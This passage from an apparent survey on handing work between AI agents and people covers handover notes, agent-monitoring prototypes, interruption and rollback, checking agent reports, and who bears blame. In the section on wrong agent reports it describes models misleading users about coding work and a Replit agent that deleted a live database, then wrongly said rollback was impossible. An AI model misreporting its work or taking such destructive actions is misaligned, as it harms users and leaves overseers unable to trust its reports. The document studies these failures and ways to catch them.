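| Convert | Turns the log and the note into facts of a few fixed types, such as a location or a need | "Lily is in room 1", "Lily is in room 2", "someone in the west hall awaits a message" |
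| Align | Matches names and tries to identify vague references | The person in the west hall may be Oliver, whom the log places there |
| Compare | Classifies each fact in the note as confirmed by the log, new, or in conflict with it | Lily's two locations conflict, so the program keeps both and flags them. Oliver's message is new |
| Update | Removes facts that later events have overtaken | If Lily needed medicine and then received it, the need disappears |
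| Write | Groups the remaining facts by room and patient and has a language model write the report | The successor reads about one room at a time |

A language model also interprets the player's note and the vague references, and fixed rules handle the rest. The program records where each fact came from, but the finished report leaves this out, so a reader cannot tell whether Oliver's message appears in the log or only in the player's memory. Bishop and colleagues suggest labeling each fact with its source and listing unresolved conflicts, which the stored records would already support.

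The researchers scored each report by estimating how much searching it would save a successor and how much trouble its false statements would cause. They also calculated a combined score by adding the searching that remained to three times the trouble from false statements. The table gives medians in the study's own units, and lower numbers are better.

| Report | Cost of false statements | Combined cost |
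|---|---|---|
| The player's own note | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log only, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 275 |
| Log and note in one prompt, GPT-4.1 mini | 180 | 773 |
| Log and note reconciled, GPT-4.1 mini | 46 | 370 |
| Log and note in one prompt, GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 203 |
| Log and note reconciled, GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 233 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the reconciled reports saved significantly more searching than either the player's note or the log alone. Giving the model both sources in one prompt saved about as much searching, but the model repeated the players' mistakes and added some of its own. These false statements caused four times as much extra searching as those in the reconciled reports.

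However, the log alone did better than the reconciled report on the combined cost. The program could correct a player's mistake only if the log contradicted it, and each remaining mistake counted three times. Because the researchers chose that weight themselves, they base their conclusions on the separate scores. Still, the comparison shows that adding a person's account can make a handover worse if false information is penalized heavily enough.

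With the stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, the five-step program no longer improved scores on this task, because a single prompt did at least as well. Unlike a single prompt, though, the program leaves a record of conflicts that someone can inspect afterwards.

The program also discards much of what people put in their notes. On average, 35% of the clauses gave advice or lessons from experience, such as a tip that the waiting rooms were often worth checking. The scoring gave no credit for these clauses either. Bishop and colleagues propose keeping such advice word for word in a separate part of the report, marked as unverified.

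Nobody continued the game from any of these reports, so the scores are estimates of how useful the reports would be to a successor. The game also favoured reconciliation. Its log was always correct, unlike many real records, and the researchers had deliberately left the conversations out of it, which made the players' notes more valuable.

### Keeping track while the agent works

A person who has followed an agent's work needs to learn less from a handover note, but following it takes attention away from other things. Sidekick, the prototype with the colour-changing window, is meant to reduce the attention needed. After each action, a vision-language model compares screenshots from before and after and judges whether the action had the intended result. The window turns yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight, at which point the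 agent pauses. When the user returns to the agent's window, Sidekick plays a narrated replay of what the agent has done.

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people who did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The experimenters had the agent make two mistakes in every column of 16 entries. Participants used an ordinary chat window, a chat window with a small text display that never changed colour, or Sidekick. They also did both tasks without an agent.

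| Average result | Chat | Chat and text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent on each check | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Participants left significantly fewer errors with Sidekick than with either alternative. Their total score was significantly higher with Sidekick than with the text display, but the difference between Sidekick and ordinary chat could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). They did not check the agent significantly less often or for significantly less time with Sidekick, and their arithmetic scores, workload, trust and confidence did not differ significantly between the three versions. All three versions reduced workload compared with doing everything by hand.

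The text display did not improve on ordinary chat. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Sidekick's colours could also falsely reassure people, since its rule would leave the window green after a single wrong score followed by correct entries. Participants presumably found some mistakes through the replay or the small screenshots, but the experiment tested all the features together, so their separate effects are unknown.

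*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that may run for hours while the user gives them only a few seconds at a time. It proposes three ways for the user to return to a task: giving or changing the goal in words ("Delegate"), using a control such as a pause button ("Adjust"), and looking at the current state ("Check"). For each task, the software stores the goal, constraints, observed state, available actions and history.

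In their prototype, Orvlet, each task appears as a small label at the edge of the screen that fades after three seconds without activity. If the agent needs an answer, its question waits there while the cursor stays in the document the user is writing. For the Lisbon trip, the label could read "hotel payment unconfirmed". Orvlet shows that such an interface can be built, but Jin and colleagues report no user study to test whether it saves attention. The stored record is still useful for handovers because it already holds most of what a good note contains. An agent that kept it up to date would not have to reconstruct its work when someone interrupted it.

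In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) go further by having the user supervise the results instead of the agent's steps. Their prototype, TaskVM, shows three things for each part of a task: the value the user wants, anything that must stay the same, and what the application currently displays. For example, when a user postpones a project briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. The user edits the desired value, and the agent operates the applications until the displayed value matches it.

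In the main study, 37 people supervised an agent through TaskVM and through a chat interface. They watched recordings of the agent's work, so it performed identically in both.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | yes |
| Feeling able to correct and redirect the agent (1–7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | yes |
| Satisfaction with the support (1–7) | 5.66 | 4.95 | yes |
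| Perceived transparency (1–7) | 5.07 | 4.50 | no |
| Usability (0–100) | 70.7 | 60.1 | no |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 29.8 | 39.1 | no |
| Questions about the task answered correctly | 85% | 73% | no |
| Interventions with the right result by the end | 51% | 51% | no |
| Median time to intervene | 85 s | 66 s | no |

Participants felt more in control with TaskVM than with chat, but the study gives no firm evidence that they understood the task better or intervened more successfully. Only eight people answered the questions about the task with both interfaces, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in understanding. Participants were about 70% confident in their answers with either interface, but got every answer right only 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with chat.

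Eighteen people intervened successfully only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. If success with the two interfaces were independent, about nine people should have succeeded with both. This split suggests that something in the design, perhaps the order or choice of tasks, largely determined who succeeded with which interface. Yang and colleagues treat the equal success rates as a check that the two conditions offered similar opportunities to intervene. On either reading, the rates are little evidence of which interface helps people more.

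Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live agent and their own tasks. They reported a low workload, but TaskVM had reduced this group's workload more than other participants' in the first study, so their ratings can't be generalised to everyone.

### Interrupting, taking over and undoing

A user who notices a problem can interrupt the agent or take over from it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 22 agent systems, distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the person also takes direct control of the browser, the document or a step in the agent's workflow. A user who only wants to correct an instruction can interrupt the agent and then let it continue. If a user takes over without first stopping the agent, the two may accidentally share control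 and both edit the same form.

Feng and colleagues point out that a designer also has to decide what happens to an action in progress. Stopping at once may leave a form half filled in or a file half copied. Finishing the current step avoids that, but that step may be the payment the user was trying to prevent.

TaskVM stops at the end of the current step. The language model may still be choosing its next action when the user changes the goal, so TaskVM numbers each version of the task and discards any proposed action that belongs to an old version. For example, the user might pause the model while it is choosing an action under version 4, then pick a different hotel, which creates version 5. If the model then proposes to pay for the old hotel, the software does not carry out the click. But if the agent had already clicked before the user paused it, the version number could not undo the payment.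 In an automated benchmark, TaskVM paused or stopped when told to in all 36 tasks.

Rollback is an attempt to return to an earlier state. Yang and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three types by how far a rollback can undo them. The agent can fully undo a reversible action, for instance by clearing an unsent draft. It can offset a compensatable action with another one, such as a message cancelling a mistaken invitation, although people will still have read the invitation. A rollback cannot change an irreversible action, such as completing a payment or deleting an account. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it can restore and which effects will remain.

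An action can also become harder to undo over time. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday is easy to cancel on Thursday but may be irreversible on Saturday. A handover note should therefore give the cancellation deadline as well as the policy.

In the main study, 11 of the 37 people used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in total, mostly in tasks that did not ask for an undo. In the chat version, two people used it, four times in total. But in the benchmark, TaskVM restored the earlier state in only four of the six cases that tested this. Two ordinary agents restored nothing in eight cases, but they had no rollback command. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, the only failure was also a rollback. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to check the result of a rollback as carefully as the original task, particularly if the undo button encourages people to take more risks.

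### Giving the work back

Suppose the user takes over the Lisbon booking, learns that the first hotel has no reservation, and books a cheaper hotel. The user then hands the task back so the agent can arrange the airport transfer. If the agent resumes its old plan, it will find "book hotel" unfinished and may reserve a second room. The handback rate in the browser study by Guo and colleagues would not reveal this error, because it did not measure whether the agent respected the user's changes.

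An agent can avoid the second booking by comparing records of the state when it lost control and when it regained it. It should reload the relevant pages before comparing, since its last screenshots may be out of date. Each difference is a change made by the person, another user or the website. The agent can then remove the steps that are no longer needed and make a new plan for the rest that preserves these changes.

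TaskVM has most of the features this needs. It rechecks the applications, and if someone else has changed a value, it marks the conflict and prompts the user to resolve it instead of overwriting the change. The user can also mark the new hotel as something to preserve. Yang and colleagues designed the conflict markers mainly for outside edits, such as a colleague changing a shared document, and their user study did not measure the quality of handbacks.

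The comparison shows what changed but not why. The user may have chosen the new hotel for its price, location or cancellation policy, and the agent needs to know the reason to choose a suitable replacement if that hotel later cancels. The new booking may also conflict with the original goal, for instance if the hotel is too far from the conference to walk. The agent should then point out the conflict but leave the booking alone, because the user made the choice later and probably knew something the agent did not.

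Some changes leave no record that the agent can see. The user may have phoned the hotel to request a late arrival, or booked through a website the agent cannot open. Privacy protections can also leave gaps. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in which OpenAI's browser agents stop taking their regular screenshots on sensitive sites, such as a bank's. Without screenshots from that period, the agent has to rely on the state it finds afterwards and on what the person says. A short restatement by the agent, as in I-PASS, would cover many of these cases: "You have booked a different hotel, so only the airport transfer is left. Is that right?"

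### When the agent's report is wrong

A person who takes over work from an agent relies on the agent's account of it, and agents often report success when they have not succeeded. In the week-long study by Peng and colleagues, the agent made a mistake in nearly one in four of the tasks it reported as complete, even without counting the choices it made for the user.

*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that in a coding test, the earlier model o3 misled the user about its work in 47.4% of cases, compared with 16.5% for GPT-5. When testers removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9% of the time. Deception rates were much lower in a sample representing ordinary ChatGPT conversations, at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5. OpenAI was testing its own products, and newer models have replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide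 to current agents. Still, the gap between the coding test and ordinary conversations suggests that false reports are most likely when a model cannot do what the user asked, which is when the user most needs an accurate report.

An agent's report can also be wrong about what can be recovered. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database and then said a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

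A false report can be a mistake rather than anything like deception. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary agent in their benchmark often declared a task finished before the website had saved the change. The agent had clicked the right button, and its report would have been true if the site had responded as expected. Even an accurate account of its reasoning would not have revealed the problem, and the hint experiments showed that written reasoning can also leave out what mattered.

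The user therefore needs evidence from outside the report. The available sources can show different things about whether the agent booked the Lisbon hotel.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | That the agent reports a booking | Any error or omission by the agent |
| A log of its actions | That it submitted the payment at 14:32 and the page froze | Whether the hotel received the payment |
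| The hotel's bookings page, freshly loaded | That the hotel's website lists the room | Whether the bank took the right amount |
| The bank statement | That the money left the account | Whether the room is for the right nights |

The log is the best source for what the agent did, such as whether it ran a test or opened a document. The application's state is better evidence of the result, because a log can accurately record a click that had no effect.

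TaskVM automates the check on the result. Before marking a task as finished, the software makes a separate call to the language model, which examines new screenshots without access to the agent's reasoning. This call checks for evidence that the change happened during the task, so that a result that was already in place doesn't count as the agent's work. It also checks that the items the user wanted to preserve still have the same values.

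In the benchmark, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. With so few tasks, differences of three or four could easily be due to chance. TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, while the other two took roughly four and three. It also differed from them in much more than the final check, so the benchmark does not show how much the check contributed. The scores count correct outcomes, but counting false claims of completion would have tested the checker more directly.

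All of TaskVM's roles used the same language model, so the checker could misread a screen in the same way as the agent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the roles does not rule out such errors. They also note that a screen showing a changed booking does not prove that the airline has processed the refund.

Checking every claim would take time, and asking the user to do it would bring back approval fatigue. It makes more sense to check the claims that would cause serious problems if they were wrong, starting with those about payments, deletions and messages to other people. In the Lisbon example, loading the hotel's bookings page takes a few seconds and could save the user from paying €420 twice.

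## Who is responsible when control is shared

If the user in the Lisbon example trusts the agent's first note and pays for the hotel twice, the mistake is in one sense theirs because they clicked the button, but the note gave them no reason to check.

Philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A handover can leave someone without that control or knowledge. A driver who hears an alert a fifth of a second before a collision can do almost nothing to prevent it. The captain of flight 006 had working controls but did not know how much the autopilot had been correcting for. In both cases, the duty to act passed to the person immediately, whether or not they could carry it out.

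The law does not always require both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) note in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some civil liability requires little more than having caused the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A person or company may therefore owe compensation without having committed a crime.

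### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, despite having only limited control over it. She argues that this protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

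One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also left a recurring filter problem unsolved. Within two weeks, a newspaper's front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects to explanations that consider only their errors.

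She finds a more formal version of the problem in aviation, where nobody has certified the autopilot software and the pilot as a combination. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as on Air France flight 447, only the pilot can count as having failed.

Blame can fall on the manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones form most readily just after a highly publicised accident. This is plausible,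 but she bases it on a few selected cases.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two conditions that can also apply to cars and other machines.

The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them, even when circumstances change. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, because it was tracking the snow rather than the animal.

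The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designed or used the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to avoid a crash but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With a machine, responsibility can trace back to a designer or a manager.

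The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander has both kinds of understanding, and the result is a "responsibility gap".

On this account, a person can operate a system without having meaningful control of it, and a system can be under meaningful control while nobody is operating it. The conditions don't determine how to divide blame among several people, and people can disagree about which reasons a system should track.

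### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash.

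| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2–2.5 s | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
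| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's previous movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to intervene during the delay, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

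The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been dealing with the car's tablet, but it had last required her input about 19 minutes earlier. The car had warned her then that it was about to disengage, and she had taken control three seconds later, so she could respond to a timely alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

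Uber had removed several other protections. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done less well.

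Less than five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The company had video of its operators but rarely checked it. This operator had never been reprimanded and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

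In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

This case is only partly a moral crumple zone. Elish points out that soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. But the operator had more control than Elish's definition implies. She had working brakes, three weeks of training and a clear instruction to watch the road. Still, her inattention was a known effect of monitoring a machine that rarely needs help, as Bainbridge had explained decades earlier. Her employer was in a better position than she was to plan for it.

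The car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond properly to a person in its path. Tracing leads to several people, including the operator, whose responsibility goes back to her decision to watch her phone, much as a drunk driver's goes back to the decision to drink. Someone at Uber also decided to remove the second operator, and someone chose a silent delay over an immediate alert. The operator's fault does not remove theirs, but only she was prosecuted.

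### How people and juries divide blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control of a car in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, was in primary control, and the other was supposed to step in if necessary. If only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both made errors, they blamed the machine less.

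Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that national safety laws might therefore work better than standards set by courts. The experiments support this concern but can't confirm it, because real jurors hear days of evidence and discuss it with one another. The Tempe crash is the kind of case Awad and colleagues have in mind, since both the software and the operator failed.

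A federal jury in Miami considered another such case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, in August 2025. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and was reaching for it with Autopilot on. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for watching the road. Tesla argued that he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

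The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

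The driver received twice as much blame as the company, which fits the pattern in the experiments. But one verdict can't show that jurors were biased, because a driver who reaches for a phone instead of watching the road may deserve most of the blame. The punitive damages also suggest that the jury did not treat his mistake as an excuse for Tesla's. Shares of fault must add up to 100%, so each point assigned to the driver reduces the company's share, but punitive damages are a separate judgement on how badly the company behaved.

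### Moving responsibility to the maker

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility before a crash happens. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but is not driving it. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

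The immunity can end with a handover. When the car issues a transition demand, the user-in-charge has a set period to take control. If they take over, they become the driver. If they do nothing, they lose the immunity when the period ends. Suppose the period is ten seconds and the car runs a red light after six. The user-in-charge would not normally be guilty of that offence. If the same thing happened after twelve seconds, the law would treat them as the driver, even if they had not touched the controls.

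That could turn an unresponsive user into a moral crumple zone. However, the Act requires that users be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to respond, and that the car be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't. In practice, this protection depends on how regulators define "enough time", and takeover experiments have not produced a single safe figure.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates injured people first, without waiting for the courts to settle who was responsible, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was. The 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary assistance system is self-driving. It gives no immunity to the driver of a level 2 car. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

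UN vehicle rules leave national law to decide who pays and who goes to court, but they affect what evidence is available. Regulation 157 requires an automated lane keeping system to record when it was switched on and off, when it issued a transition demand and when it began an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre. These records can show whether a driver had ten seconds to respond or none, but not what the driver understood. An amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, in force since 2022, lets a suitable automated system satisfy the rule that every moving vehicle must have a driver, if national law allows it.

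The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to manage safety throughout a system's life, present a structured argument that the system is safe, and monitor its performance on the road. Such rules would have been relevant to the Tempe crash because Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

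### Article 14 and nominal oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirement, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

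These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval. An agent that books hotels would not normally count as high-risk.

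The case for a human overseer is that a person can notice situations a machine was not built to handle, and can refuse to go along with it. In Tempe, an attentive person would probably have changed the outcome. But critics argue that organisations can name an overseer without giving that person real influence. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, the use of flattering environmental claims to sell a product. They argue that the phrase blurs the difference between receiving information and controlling a decision. Someone who gets a copy of every decision is "in the loop" in the everyday sense, but may be unable to change any of them.

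The law can give organisations a reason to have a person approve every recommendation. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", and an organisation might argue that a decision approved by a person falls outside that description. Regulators can reject that argument, and the UK's data protection authority insists that human input be meaningful. Wilson and colleagues say that organisations rarely explain how they will ensure that it is. They cite Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies can give public bodies an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding accountability for the harm.

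An analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI alone was better than the person, the combination tended to do worse than the AI. This weakens the assumption that adding a person always makes a decision safer. But a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than the person alone. An overseer may also be there to hear appeals or catch rare disasters, which average accuracy hardly reflects.

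### Testing overseers and placing duties on designers

Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. An organisation could test whether its overseers can by planting known errors among real cases and measuring how people respond, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission prompts. The test should also count correct decisions that the overseer wrongly changes.

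Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Suppose also that its overseers catch 14% of the errors, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, and overturn 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Without overseers | With overseers |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors that remain | 50 | 43 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 0 | 19 |
| Total wrong decisions | 50 | 62 |

Here the overseers correct seven real errors but introduce 19, so they make the results worse. They could still be worthwhile if the seven were much more serious than the 19, so the test has to measure harm as well as accuracy. It also has to last long enough for the overseers to get bored. People who see a planted error every hour may stay more alert than people who see a real one every few months, in which case a short test would overstate how much protection overseers provide.

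If overseers fail such a test, blaming them individually is unlikely to help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must let users find out beforehand whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to. They also call for research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, and for better training and licensing where they are not. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars a separate lane away from cyclists and pedestrians.

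Feng and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators check whether an AI agent's controls behave as required. An evaluator could press "stop" halfway through a payment and see what happens. Feng and colleagues also warn that requiring a user to watch the agent doesn't guarantee attention, so an evaluator would have to test the user's performance as well as the button. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made similar recommendations for test cars. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing operators' inattention before allowing tests, and asked the federal road safety agency to require and evaluate safety assessments.

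One objection is that operators may take less care if they expect the company to be blamed. That would be a good reason to leave operators some responsibility, as both the UK Act and the Benavides verdict do. Another objection is that designers can't foresee every failure, but they can still be responsible for the foreseeable ones, such as the Tempe operator's inattention.

A company can also remove the overseer's role. According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving project after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. Without a driver in the car to blame, responsibility may shift to other people on the road. Google attributed nearly all of its test cars' accidents to other drivers, and many were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have contributed to some of them by driving more cautiously than people expected. Before Tempe,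 Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The drivers behind may well have been at fault in many of these collisions, but investigators would need to know how the test car had braked before putting all the blame on them.
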